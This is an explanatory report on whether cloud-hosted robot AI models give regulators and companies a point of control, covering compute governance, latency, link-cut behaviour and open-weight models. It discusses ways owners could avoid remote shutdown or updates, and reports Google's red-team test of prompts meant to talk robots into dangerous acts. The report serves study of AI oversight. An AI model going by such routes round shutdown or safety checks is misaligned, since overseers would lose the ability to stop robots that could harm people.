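# Whether cloud-hosted AI robots give humans a point of control

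## What it means to run a robot from the cloud, and what a point of control is

A cloud-hosted robot needs an AI model running on remote computers, usually in a data centre, for at least part of its normal work. The robot sends camera images and an instruction over a network, and gets back either a short description of what to do next or a series of movements to carry out. Other robots run the whole model on a computer inside the body, and some factories run it on a server in the building.

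The roboticist James Kuffner, then at Google, coined the term "cloud robotics" in 2010. He proposed that robots could use computing power in data centres, and share maps, object models and learned skills through them, instead of each machine carrying everything it needed.

If a robot does part of its computing on somebody else's machines, whoever runs, rents out or regulates those machines may be able to monitor, restrict or stop the robot from a distance. Whether they can depends on which part of the computing happens remotely, who controls that part, and how well the robot works without it.

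### From a spoken instruction to a motor command

Suppose someone in a kitchen tells a robot to take the lid off the soup and stir it. Many robots that can act on an open request like this use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes in images and text and outputs robot movements. Developers often split the job between two layers. A large planning layer works out what to do and runs a few times a second or less. A small action layer turns the plan into motor commands up to hundreds of times a second.

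In *Hi Robot* (2025), the planning layer is a model that receives the camera images and the person's request and writes a short command in plain language. The model runs only at set intervals or when the person speaks again. For the soup, the first command might be "grasp the pot lid", followed by commands to put the lid down and pick up a spoon. A planner also needs a record of what the robot has already done, so *τ0-VLA* (2026) gives its high-level model a running memory, which the model updates before it issues each new subtask. Google's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) calls the planning layer an "orchestrator".

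The action layer takes the command "grasp the pot lid", the latest images and the positions of the robot's joints, and computes how the robot should move. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) breaks this subtask into moving up 22 steps, left 23 and down 23, then closing the gripper. Many VLAs output such movements in batches, called action chunks, so that the robot can keep moving while the model computes the next batch. But Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* that the more of a batch the robot executes before it requests another, the slower it reacts when its surroundings change.

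*Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) describes how data gets from camera to motor. A program on the robot keeps the latest images from an overhead camera and two wrist cameras, together with the joint readings. At a set rate, another program takes a snapshot of this data and sends it with the instruction to a server with a graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models). The server runs the VLA and returns an action chunk with timing information. Some of the movements in the chunk are out of date by the time it arrives, so the robot's software works out where to join it, blends the new movements into the old ones and stores the result in a buffer. A separate program reads the buffer and sends single commands to the motors at the full control rate, so the arm doesn't freeze every time the network is slow.

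The request contains pictures of the kitchen, so whoever runs the server can in principle look at them. But the server can be nearby, and the model can even run on the same machine as the software that sends the request. In that case, the software can pass the request through shared memory instead of over a network, and the rest of the design stays the same. Whoever sets up the robot therefore chooses where the model runs, and can change this later if the hardware is good enough.

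### Three places for the computers

Jiang and colleagues, most of them at the chip maker Nvidia, distinguish between a computer on the robot, a server close to the robot, and a server in a distant data centre. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, calls these device, edge and cloud. The word "edge" refers to how near a server is, not who owns it, and an edge server may belong to a phone company. Ownership matters more for control, so the useful category is the on-premises server, a computer at the robots' work site that the site's operator owns or leases and that is not part of a public cloud.

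*VLA-ULAP* (2026) notes that running a large model onboard uses a lot of power, while running it on a remote server adds delay. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) favours a nearby server for factories, because one machine can serve several robots and spare their batteries. *Habilis-β* (2026) argues for onboard computing, which leaves a robot less exposed to unreliable networks and remote services. Buyers would see this as reliability, but it also means that nobody can stop the robot through the remote service.

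Developers usually divide the work according to how much delay each part can tolerate. As *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) observes, an answer from the cloud describes the scene as it was when the camera took the picture. If someone has moved the pot since then, the gripper will miss it. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) concludes that the model that issues movements belongs on the robot or close to it. Choosing the next subtask can tolerate more delay, so the planning layer can sit in any of the three places, while the action layer tends to sit onboard or on a nearby server. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that, for remotely controlled machines in general, long-range planning and fleet coordination suit the cloud,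 while fast safety-critical loops usually need to stay local.

Google broke with this pattern in its first *Gemini Robotics* (2025) model. It put most of the action model in a data centre and left only a small decoder on the robot's onboard computer, with about a quarter of a second between a camera image and the resulting batch of movements. Cutting the link affects this kind of cloud-hosted robot differently from one that gets only its subtasks from the cloud. The first needs the cloud for every batch of movements, while the second could at least finish grasping the lid.

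Jiang and colleagues give a performance reason to expect the second design to be more common. In most of the set-ups they examined, splitting one VLA between a server and the robot was slower than running it all onboard, because the server had to send the robot a large set of intermediate results. Their figures are estimates from a mathematical model of chips and networks, for one family of VLAs, so they aren't evidence against Google's working system, whose parts may exchange less data. Splitting the system between the planning layer and the action layer avoids the problem, because the server has to send back little more than a sentence, so the planning layer looks like the part most likely to stay in the cloud.

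Whether a robot needs the cloud also depends on its model and its onboard chip, and a newer chip may remove the need. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) describes two-armed robots whose VLA has to run on a data-centre chip because the onboard hardware is too weak, and gives π0, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), as an example. But Jiang and colleagues estimate that a recent onboard computer runs π0 at an acceptable speed. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) likewise reports that better hardware is making onboard operation increasingly feasible.

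### Governance points, chokepoints and the powers of a link

A governance point is a place in a system where a person or body can observe, set conditions on or stop what the system does. A chokepoint is a governance point that users cannot easily bypass. The account through which the soup robot reaches its planning model is a governance point because the company behind the model can close it. It is a chokepoint only if the robot's owner cannot get a good enough model elsewhere. Governance points are easy to find in a cloud-hosted robot, but showing that one is a chokepoint takes much more evidence.

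A remote link can confer four powers: to see what the robot is doing, to set conditions on it, to stop it, and to change its software. They need not come together. Five kinds of body might hold some of them:

- a compute provider, which rents out computing power
- a model provider, which runs a model and sells access to it over the internet
- a fleet operator, which runs a group of robots and holds the remote link to them
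- the manufacturer
- the state

The model provider can see the most through the model link, since its servers receive the images and the instruction. The compute provider ordinarily sees much less. According to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), a data-centre operator knows how many chips of which type a customer uses, when it uses them, and how much internet traffic passes through. From the traffic, the operator might infer that the customer is running a model for users rather than training one. It would not learn what task the robot is doing, but it could still stop the model by switching the machines off.

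A provider can set conditions on the customer or on the task. It can refuse service until a customer proves its identity, and a model provider can also have the planning model refuse certain instructions.

The power to change software is the most far-reaching. A model provider that replaces the model on its servers changes the behaviour of every robot that uses it. A manufacturer can similarly change an onboard model if the robot accepts updates over a network, so even a robot with no cloud-hosted model can have a remote governance point. This power can also do the most damage if misused. Ali and colleagues list unsafe model updates and stolen credentials among the cloud failures that can alter what a machine physically does.

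One company may fill several of these roles. Google, for instance, rents out cloud computing and develops robot models. The state often holds no link itself and has to use laws, orders or persuasion to work through a company that does.

### Compute governance and its four properties

The idea that regulators might act through data centres comes from a wider body of work on compute governance, which means using computing power ("compute") as a lever for AI policy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that control over compute can help governments to see who is developing AI, to influence who gets the resources for it, and to enforce rules. They prefer hardware to the other things that regulators might try to control, such as data, algorithms and trained models, because hardware has four properties:

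- It is detectable. The largest AI systems run on tens of thousands of chips, in buildings the size of several football fields that draw dozens of megawatts.
- It is excludable. Whoever possesses a chip can keep other people off it, if necessary by unplugging it. Nobody can do that to a published algorithm or a downloaded model.
- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and measure how many operations they perform per second.
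- Few suppliers make it. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one company (TSMC) manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only one other company (ASML) builds, and a few large firms dominated cloud computing.

All of this applies to large clusters of data-centre chips. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute governance will work less well on small deployments. Running one copy of a model takes far less compute than training it, engineers can often compress the model to fit smaller hardware, and once its parameters are public, anyone with a suitable machine can use it. Sastry and colleagues consider regulating every deployment neither feasible nor desirable. Like Heim and colleagues, they recommend exempting small-scale computing from such rules to protect privacy and limit abuses of power. A VLA that serves one robot from one GPU is a small deployment,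 so the exemption, taken literally, would cover most individual robots, though perhaps not a service that runs the planning layer for many thousands of them.

Most of the argument fails for an onboard chip. Satellite images won't show it. Excludability works in the owner's favour, because the owner possesses the chip and can exclude everyone else. The supply chain may be just as concentrated, but that lets a chip maker or a government influence who buys the chip, and ordinarily not what the chip does afterwards. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips with built-in remote enforcement, but as an exploratory idea. Much the same applies to an on-premises server, except that the site's operator possesses it.

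One of their proposals does fit cloud-hosted robots closely. If investigators can trace a harmful output to a particular model, they write, regulators could work with the compute provider to shut the system down at once and find out who deployed it, much as authorities take an illegal website offline through its host. Tracing is the difficult part, because people who see a robot do something harmful can't see which server its requests go to. If the model runs on a computer inside the robot, there is no compute provider for regulators to work with.

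### Six questions to ask of each case

The cases in the following sections differ in hardware, law and motive, and several do not involve robots, but the same six questions apply to all of them.

1. Does the robot depend on the remote part? Less traffic is not the same as independence. *VLA-ULAP* alternates calls to a remote VLA with a tiny onboard predictor, and in simulation this roughly halved the calls, but the design still relies on the remote model for the rest.

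2. What can the holder of the link see? A company that sees only chip hours and traffic has to learn from someone else that a robot is misbehaving.

3. Can the holder act fast and selectively? Movements already in the robot's buffer may still run after the server goes silent. And if the only available switch turns off a model for every customer, using it against one robot is expensive, which will make any company slow to do it.

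4. Who may order the holder to act? Being able to stop a robot and having lawful authority to stop it are separate matters. Sastry and colleagues want strong procedural limits on any state power to shut systems down through compute providers.

5. What substitutes exist? Google's own tests of *Gemini Robotics* contain an example. Its researchers compared the cloud-hosted model with a version of π0 that they had retrained and ran on a local workstation, so a replacement was sitting in the same laboratory. It was a weaker one: on some of the harder tasks, such as wrapping a wire around headphones, only Google's model ever succeeded. That was a company testing its own product in early 2025, and the gap may have changed since. In any case a substitute doesn't have to match the original. It has to be good enough for what the owner wants done.

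6. What does the robot do when the link goes? It may finish its current batch of movements and freeze, carry on with a weaker onboard model, or enter a safe stop, a state that endangers nobody. Freezing is not always safe, for instance with a pot of soup in the gripper and a person underneath it. Ali and colleagues treat a certified local fallback as a condition for deploying cloud-controlled machines at all, and without one, the person deciding whether to cut the link has to guess at the result.

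## A robot model that needs data-centre chips: DreamZero

Some robot models, such as Nvidia's DreamZero, run on computers outside the robot because none that fits inside is fast enough. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) reports that it took two GB200s, chips that Nvidia makes for data centres, to get about seven batches of movements a second from DreamZero. Anyone who wants to run it at that speed needs such chips outside the robot. Whether this gives someone else a point of control over the robot depends on how many chips a fleet needs, where they are and who owns them.

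### How DreamZero produces movements

DreamZero is a world action model (WAM). It does the same job as a VLA, but it also generates a short video of the robot carrying out the next moments of the task, and computes the movements that match the video. Ye and colleagues at Nvidia started from an existing video generator with 14 billion parameters, which had learned from internet video how objects tend to move. They then trained it on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating a two-armed robot by remote control.

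The approach seems to help with unfamiliar tasks. On ten tasks that did not appear in the recordings, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero averaged 39.5% on a score that gives credit for partial completion. VLAs with the same additional training averaged 16.3%. Nvidia ran these tests on its own model, and a robot with an average score of 39.5% isn't ready for sale. In a separate comparison on easy pick-and-place tasks, a version with 5 billion parameters scored 21% and the full version scored 50%, so an owner can't shrink DreamZero to fit a smaller chip and expect the same performance.

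DreamZero needs a lot of computing time because a video generator of this type starts from random noise and cleans it up in repeated passes through the whole network. With 16 passes on one GPU, DreamZero took about 5.7 seconds to produce a batch of 48 movements. At 30 movements a second, a batch lasts 1.6 seconds, so the robot would have spent most of its time waiting.

Ye and colleagues first let the robot keep moving during the computation, so that the next batch only has to arrive before the current one runs out. They also cut the computing time to about 150 milliseconds, which allows the seven batches a second. To do this, they divided each pass between two chips, reused earlier results where a new pass would have changed little, and switched to lower-precision arithmetic. The last large reduction came from a retrained version, DreamZero-Flash, which needs one pass instead of the previous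 set-up's four. They aimed for a delay below about 200 milliseconds, even though a batch lasts eight times as long, so that the robot could react to what was happening in front of it.

*Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that DreamZero's two GB200 data-centre chips have about twenty times the computing power of one Jetson Thor, Nvidia's best computer for use inside robots. By simple scaling, one Thor would take about 3 seconds to produce each batch, nearly twice as long as the batch lasts, so the robot would stall after every one.

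Not all robot models need data-centre chips. Jetson AI Lab's *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor*, an Nvidia tutorial, shows developers how to run a smaller VLA on the same onboard computer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that current VLAs run at over 20 batches a second on consumer GPUs. They also suggest that smaller video models might one day let a WAM run on a light onboard device, so WAMs' dependence on remote chips may not last.

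### Battery, heat and the case for sharing

A robot could in principle carry a bigger chip, but it would also have to power and cool it. According to Chiam and colleagues, one data-centre GPU of Nvidia's Blackwell generation draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, while a humanoid robot draws a few hundred watts in normal motion and stores about 2 kilowatt-hours in its battery. On these figures, the body and one chip would empty the battery in a little over an hour, and the body and two chips in about 40 minutes, so their claim that the chip would drain it in minutes is an exaggeration. The chip alone would still use several times as much power as the rest of the robot, which would also have to carry the cooling equipment. A Thor draws 40 to 130 watts. A robot that sends its images elsewhere for processing needs only 20 to 30 watts for its onboard computer and radio.

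Once the chip is outside the robot, several robots can share it. Chiam and colleagues compare how much scarce manufacturing capacity each arrangement uses. A data-centre GPU needs a much larger amount of advanced silicon than a Thor, but if more than about seven robots share the GPU, each robot needs less than it would with its own Thor. For memory chips, the break-even point is about five robots. The difference isn't yet a reason to choose the cloud, because a million Thor-class chips would take only about ten thousand wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips), very little compared with the demand from data centres. Chiam and colleagues expect the supply to tighten only when robots need tens of millions of chips a year, well after 2030.

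They also expect the incentive to use data centres to grow with the range of work a robot does. A robot with one repetitive job needs little planning, so its whole model can be small, but one that handles open-ended requests needs a large planning layer. They predict that Nvidia and Google will lean towards the cloud, while smaller companies with narrow tasks will start with onboard models. Figure already runs its Helix model entirely inside the robot.

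DreamZero doesn't fit this argument well. Chiam and colleagues want to move the planning layer into the data centre because it can tolerate delay, but DreamZero is closer to an action layer. Its memory covers only about six seconds, and Ye and colleagues say that long tasks would require either a separate planner or a much longer memory. Because DreamZero sends movements to the robot, a robot that runs it remotely needs the link from one second to the next, much like one that uses Google's first Gemini Robotics model.

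### π0.7 runs remotely, but may not have to

Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops models for other companies' robots, runs its π0.7 model on a single H100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU. *π0.7* (2026), by Bo Ai, Ashwin Balakrishna and colleagues, gives a computing time of 38 milliseconds per batch for the simplest version, and up to 127 milliseconds with a memory of earlier images and some other additions. An optional second model generates pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. It needs four more H100s and takes 1.25 seconds per set of pictures, during which π0.7 keeps the robot moving.

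The researchers trained π0.7 to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds. At the model's slowest setting, this leaves about 110 milliseconds for the network. Modal (2026), a company that rents out cloud GPUs, reports that serving Physical Intelligence's robots from its data centres adds 10 to 15 milliseconds if the GPUs are in a region near the robots. The server therefore doesn't have to be in the same building as the robot, or even the same country, so a government that wants to act through the server may find that it is abroad.

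It is less clear how often Physical Intelligence works this way. Chiam and colleagues list π0.7 as a model that does not run on the robot itself. A personal blog, *The Cloud Ate the Robot* (2026), quotes a co-founder as saying that almost all the company's robot evaluations use a model in a data centre. But Modal, which has an incentive to promote the cloud, describes local GPUs as the standard arrangement and remote ones as an option for robots without a GPU or for models too large for the robot's GPU. π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, compared with DreamZero's 14 billion. Since its predecessor π0.5 runs on a Thor, π0.7 might run on one too, perhaps more slowly. Physical Intelligence therefore seems to use remote serving at least partly for convenience, and if that is the reason, it could stop.

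The company has since started to sell remote access. In October 2026 it opened a waiting list for an API, which lets a customer's software call a model over the internet. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains that customers upload recordings of their task, adapt a model to it on computers that the company manages, and connect their robots to the adapted model through a hosted gateway. Wataru Nakamura (中村 航) reports in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業* (2026) that some early users had connection problems. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal for the industry* compares such services with the APIs of large language models, whose customers never receive the models' parameters.

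Nvidia, by contrast, has published DreamZero's parameters, so a user needs powerful chips but not a model provider. A user of the Pi API may need less powerful chips, but can't download the hosted model and run it on them. Physical Intelligence could cut off that user by closing their account, whereas a rule aimed at cloud companies could affect a DreamZero user only if the chips are in a cloud.

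### How many robots can one chip serve?

Chiam and colleagues tested how many robots could share a B300, another of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, if all of them used DreamZero.

1. They installed most of the speed-ups that Ye and colleagues had described, and set the model to make a single pass per batch.
2. They served the robots one after another. One DreamZero request already keeps the whole chip busy, so working on several at once would only make every robot wait longer.
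3. They set the deadline at 1.6 seconds, the length of one batch. A request had to travel to the chip, wait its turn, go through the model and return within that time, or the robot would run out of movements and stall.
4. They then looked at the 99th-percentile response time, the time within which 99 out of 100 requests come back. The average would be misleading, because a single late batch is enough to stop a robot in the middle of a movement.

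With seven robots, the maximum, the 99th-percentile response time was 1.16 seconds and no batch came late. Each robot sent one request every 1.6 seconds, which left the chip about 0.23 seconds per request.

The test measured only response times, so the robots may have done their tasks poorly. Chiam and colleagues used DreamZero-Flash's single pass but not its retraining, and they say they did not validate task quality. In Ye and colleagues' earlier table-clearing test, the ordinary model scored 83% with four passes and 52% with one, while the retrained version scored 74% with one. Retraining should leave the running time about the same, so the timing results probably apply to the retrained version too, but nobody has shown that seven robots sharing one chip do their jobs well.

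The 1.6-second deadline is also generous, at eight times the delay that Ye and colleagues aimed for, and a robot may be acting on a picture more than a second old. If its software discards movements whose time has passed, as the design in *Toward Real-Time VLAs* does, a batch that arrives after 1.16 seconds has only 0.44 seconds of motion left. Seven robots per chip is therefore an estimate of how many can keep moving, perhaps while folding towels that nobody else touches. The number would be lower for robots that work among people, and Ye and colleagues used two chips for one robot.

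Chiam and colleagues assumed that the network adds 10 milliseconds to each round trip, which they say means a server on site. Going by Modal's figure of 10 to 15 milliseconds, a nearby cloud region could come close. The slowest responses arrived with 0.44 seconds to spare, so in theory the trip could take much longer. But real delays vary, and Chiam and colleagues warn that when a moving robot switches from one Wi-Fi access point to another, the interruption alone can use up the time available. Because the test used a fixed delay of 10 milliseconds, it can't show whether a distant data centre would have worked.

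The figure of seven also applies to one unusually computationally demanding model. A VLA uses much less of the chip's arithmetic capacity for each request, so one chip can process requests from many robots in a single batch. Chiam and colleagues expect the number of robots it serves to grow almost in proportion to the batch size.

### A million robots and a factory with 56

Suppose that a million robots use DreamZero, at seven robots per chip:

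1,000,000 ÷ 7 ≈ 143,000 chips

At 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips alone would draw 170 to 200 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues had this kind of hardware in mind when they called compute detectable and quantifiable. If a few cloud companies owned the chips, the data centres would seem to be a real point of control, because a regulator would need to deal with only those companies. The robots' owners would also have trouble getting round a refusal of service. They couldn't buy 143,000 replacement chips in a week, and the computers inside their robots would be too slow to run the model.

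Nobody runs a million robots this way today, and the number of data-centre chips they would need depends heavily on the assumptions. It would be two million with two chips for each robot, as in the set-up of Ye and colleagues. It could be far below 143,000 with a VLA that shares chips well, and it would be zero with a VLA that runs on a Thor.

Now take one factory with 56 robots:

56 ÷ 7 = 8 chips

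Eight B300s fit in a single server, the setup that Chiam and colleagues use in their cost comparison with 56 Thors. The chips would draw about 10 kilowatts. The factory can buy the server, put it in a room next to the production line and download DreamZero. It then doesn't need a public cloud, and no model provider can stop the robots by closing the factory's account. The images needn't leave the building. A regulator who asked every cloud company in the country for a list of its robot customers would not find this factory. The robots can still be switched off through the server, but only the factory's staff control it.

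A million robots in factories of 56 would need about 17,900 servers, one at each site. These would contain 143,000 chips, the same total as in the first sum. A government could still restrict who buys the chips, since Nvidia makes all of them. But once the servers were running, nobody outside the factories could stop the robots by withdrawing computing power. The total supports the chokepoint claim only if we also assume that the chips are in a few data centres with a few owners.

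That assumption is more plausible for robots in homes and small businesses than for those in large factories. A household with one robot would use only a seventh of a B300, so it would probably rent a share from a cloud or settle for an onboard model, and a café or small workshop would probably do much the same. A large factory has enough robots to fill a server and good reasons to keep it nearby, including the variable delays of a long network path. So control through the cloud, if it works at all for models that need as much compute as DreamZero, should work better for scattered robots in homes and shops than for big industrial fleets. The exception would be a factory that wants a model its developer offers only through an API, since the factory couldn't run that model on its own server.

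### What happens when the link drops

Every robot that relies on a remote model needs a way to detect when the model stops responding. Chiam and colleagues list three. A latency watchdog is a timer on the robot that raises an alarm if a reply takes too long. A heartbeat is a short message that the two ends exchange at regular intervals, and the robot treats the link as dead if several fail to arrive. A staleness bound prevents the robot from carrying out commands based on pictures older than a set limit, such as half a second. When one of these triggers, a simple local controller has to take over.

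How long the robot keeps working depends on which part of its model ran remotely. The times below follow from the batch lengths, provided the robot's software doesn't stop it earlier.

| What stops arriving | What the robot can still do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Movements from DreamZero | Finish the current batch | At most 1.6 seconds |
| Movements from π0.7 | Finish the current batch of 50 movements | At most 1 second, at 50 movements a second |
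| π0.7's pictures of the scene to aim for | Continue with the last pictures or without any | No fixed limit, perhaps with worse results |
| Subtasks from a remote planning layer | Carry on with the last subtask | Until the subtask ends or a staleness bound triggers |

The third row is possible because *π0.7* left out parts of the input at random during training, so the model can work with whatever parts it gets. Withdrawing the four extra H100s would make the robot less capable but would not stop it.

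The last row matters most for control, because the planning layer is the part developers are most likely to leave in the cloud. Cutting the link to it does not by itself stop the motors. The action layer normally keeps following the latest plan until a new one arrives, even if none ever does. A robot that was stirring soup when the link failed may keep stirring until it finishes, or until the instruction passes an age limit programmed into the robot. Without such a limit, cutting the link may have no visible effect for quite some time.

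A robot that has run out of movements is still switched on. π0.7's robots use a simple controller that pushes each joint towards a target position. When no new targets arrive, a controller like this would ordinarily hold the arm where it is, with the motors still under power, which could hurt someone if the arm is pressing on them. A vehicle that stops abruptly in a traffic lane can also be dangerous.

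Cutting the cloud connection also leaves the robot with some abilities that run onboard. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* argues that reflexes belong on the robot, such as stopping on contact with an obstacle, tightening the grip on a slipping object and pulling back an arm that meets too much resistance. In *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity*, Liu, Ohsita and colleagues (2026) describe a design in which a cloud model tells a mobile robot roughly where to go, and an onboard controller finds the path and handles safety. The robot can follow its current instruction through an area without coverage, but it has to receive the next one before it finishes the current one.

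Liu and colleagues want to prevent such robots from getting stuck. Their robot has a map of the signal strength in the building and an estimate of how long the cloud will take to answer. It uses these to choose where to send its next request and to steer so that it will still have coverage when the answer arrives. In a simulated building, with signal strengths based on real measurements, this method had the highest task success and the fewest failed requests of those they compared. The tests covered only driving from point to point, not handling objects.

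Work like this makes robots more reliable, but it can also make them slower to stop when someone cuts the link. A robot usually can't distinguish a deliberate cut from a dead spot in the Wi-Fi, so it responds to both in the same way. Longer batches, a spare onboard model or a generous staleness bound would keep it working through more network failures, but also keep it running for longer after a deliberate cut. With a strict staleness bound, it would stop almost at once after a cut, but also at every brief network interruption, which few factories would accept.

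How well the switch works therefore depends heavily on whoever writes the robot's onboard software, usually well before anyone thinks of using the switch. A model provider or server operator that wants to stop a particular robot would do better to send it a stop command while the link still works, then cut the link. This requires onboard software that accepts the command and can carry it out safely.

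## Robots that carry their own model: Figure and Gemini Robotics On-Device

A robot that runs its whole model on a computer inside its body keeps working when a cloud company closes an account or switches off a server. If most robots end up like this, control through the cloud will cover only a minority of robots. This is the most serious objection to relying on the cloud for control. The American company Figure already builds humanoid robots that carry their own model, and Google supplies selected partners with a robot model that needs no network.

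### How Helix fits inside a robot

Figure introduced its Helix model in February 2025. The technical announcement, *Helix*, describes a planning layer with 7 billion parameters that updates seven to nine times a second, and an action layer with 80 million parameters that sends commands 200 times a second. Each layer runs on its own low-power GPU in the robot.

The planning layer takes in a camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and a request in ordinary language. It condenses everything relevant to the task into a list of numbers and writes the list to a shared memory. The action layer reads the latest list, combines it with newer camera images, and computes how the arms, fingers, torso and head should move. It doesn't wait for the planning layer, so the list is always slightly out of date. Figure trained the two layers with a matching delay between them so that the action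 layer would learn to work with an out-of-date list.

A cloud-hosted robot with a remote planner works much the same way, except that the planner's messages cross a network. In Helix, these messages stay in the robot's own memory, and no outside company handles them or can block them.

Helix 02 followed about a year later. It adds a third layer for balance and coordination, a network with only 10 million parameters that runs 1,000 times a second. The action layer now also controls the legs and takes input from cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presents a four-minute run in which a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen, performing 61 actions without human help. Figure chose which run to show and gives no success rate over repeated attempts.

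The announcement also gives no size for the new planning layer, and its phrase "entirely from onboard sensors" refers to the source of the data, not where the model runs. But Figure states elsewhere that Helix handles perception, movement and reasoning on board its Figure 03 robot. A buyer could check this by disconnecting the robot from the network and asking it to unload the dishwasher.

### Google's hosted and local models

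Google develops both cloud-hosted and on-device models, so comparing them gives some idea of what a robot loses without the cloud. It released the first Gemini Robotics On-Device to selected testers in June 2025, three months after the hosted Gemini Robotics. In *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*, Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, recommends the local model for places with a poor connection or none, and says developers can adapt it to a new task with 50 to 100 demonstrations. She refers them to the hosted model for the best results on unfamiliar tasks and instructions with several steps. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind makes robots independent of the cloud with Gemini On-Device* also reports that the cloud version succeeds more often on complex reasoning tasks.

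A second generation followed in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a main action model, Gemini Robotics 2; a planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2; and a lighter action model, On-Device 2, which runs on the robot. Developers can adapt On-Device 2 to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, usually with fewer than 200 examples. Parada describes only the main model as controlling a whole humanoid, including its legs.

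It isn't clear how much worse the local model performs. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists Google's success rates for the main model, which range from 32% for using a dustpan to 92% for unscrewing a light bulb, but gives none for On-Device 2.

Google announced another improved version of its hosted model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), Google's tests show a success rate 30 to 100% higher than the previous version's, depending on the task, and 20 to 30% faster work. In Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots sorted loose parts into trays for the assembly line with a 96% success rate. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says version 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which causes some delay. Mercedes-Benz could easily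 afford its own server, but Google hasn't published the model, so the factories appear to depend on Google's cloud. Google DeepMind's page on the whole family, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, still lists a lightweight model for local use.

The two kinds of model also handle dangerous requests differently. For On-Device, Parada describes a check on the meaning of requests that works through the Live API, one of Google's online services. Fox News' *New Google AI makes robots smarter without the cloud* reports that the local model has no such protection built in, and that Google advises developers to add their own. A robot with no connection therefore can't use Google's check, and has another only if the developer adds one.

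A robot with only a small onboard model may be easier to misuse as well as harder to stop from outside. For its latest safety test, Google wrote 1,500 prompts to try to talk a robot into doing something dangerous. UA.News reports a safety rate of 98.8% when the system used Gemini 4 Argon, Google's large general-purpose model, and 73.5% for ER 2. If both figures come from the same test, ER 2 failed about 22 times as often. However, Google ran the test itself, and robots have other safeguards, such as limits on force.

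Cutting the link to a robot that does use a remote planner also carries a risk. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person comes near and lets it resume once the area is clear. Developers reach ER 2 through Google's online services, so if a robot relies on it to notice people, cutting the link also removes that protection, perhaps while the arms are still moving.

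### What the maker can still do

A robot with an onboard model may still have a link to its manufacturer. Figure updates its deployed robots over the air, according to Sacra's investor analysis *Figure's Helix Threatens Model Layer*. With an update, a manufacturer could in principle make a robot refuse certain tasks or stop working.

But a robot has to be online to receive an update, and it runs the old software until it installs one. An owner who expects a hostile update can keep the robot offline, though they then miss improvements and security fixes, and they miss more when models improve quickly. A factory will probably want to reconnect for a version with twice the success rate, but missing updates probably won't matter to someone who plans to use the robot for a crime next week.

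Renting out robots may give the manufacturer another means of control. Sacra's *Figure AI* says that Figure supplies its robots as a service for a monthly subscription. A company that rents out a robot can normally demand it back, but someone has to collect it. The software could instead contact Figure's servers regularly and stop running if the subscription has lapsed. This would give Figure much stronger control, and it would make the robot depend on a remote server even though its model is onboard. Figure's descriptions of Helix mention no such check.

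Google's main power over On-Device is to choose who receives it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* directs interested developers to a waiting list, and Innovation Post reports more than 100 selected testers for the company's robot models. Google can turn down an applicant or leave a partner out of the next release. A contract might require a former partner to delete its copy, but if the partner refuses, Google has to go to court, and the robot can keep working in the meantime.

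### Published models can't be recalled

Developers of open-weight models don't choose their users. Physical Intelligence has published π0 and π0.5, along with the code to run them, in a software package called openpi. Nvidia has done the same with GR00T, a family of models for humanoid robots. Anyone can download these models, adapt them and install them on a robot.

A downloaded model is a file of numbers that anyone with the right software and a good enough chip can run without the publisher's permission. If Physical Intelligence took openpi offline tomorrow and kept all its future models private, existing copies would still work, and people who had them could pass them on. A licence can forbid some uses, which matters to a company that a court can fine, but it doesn't stop a robot whose owner ignores it.

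Figure built Helix's first planning layer by further training another developer's open-weight model. That developer has no technical means of switching off Figure's robots, and couldn't take the model back if Figure wanted to use it again. Figure has not published its trained version, so its own customers don't have the same freedom.

An open-weight model doesn't always make its user independent, though. DreamZero's parameters are public too, but a household would probably have to rent the chips to run it. Companies can't exclude a user at all when the parameters are public and the model runs on a computer the user can buy and keep. π0.5 on a Jetson Thor meets both conditions, so anyone with that combination can already use the robot without a model provider or a cloud company.

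### Whether robots will keep needing the cloud

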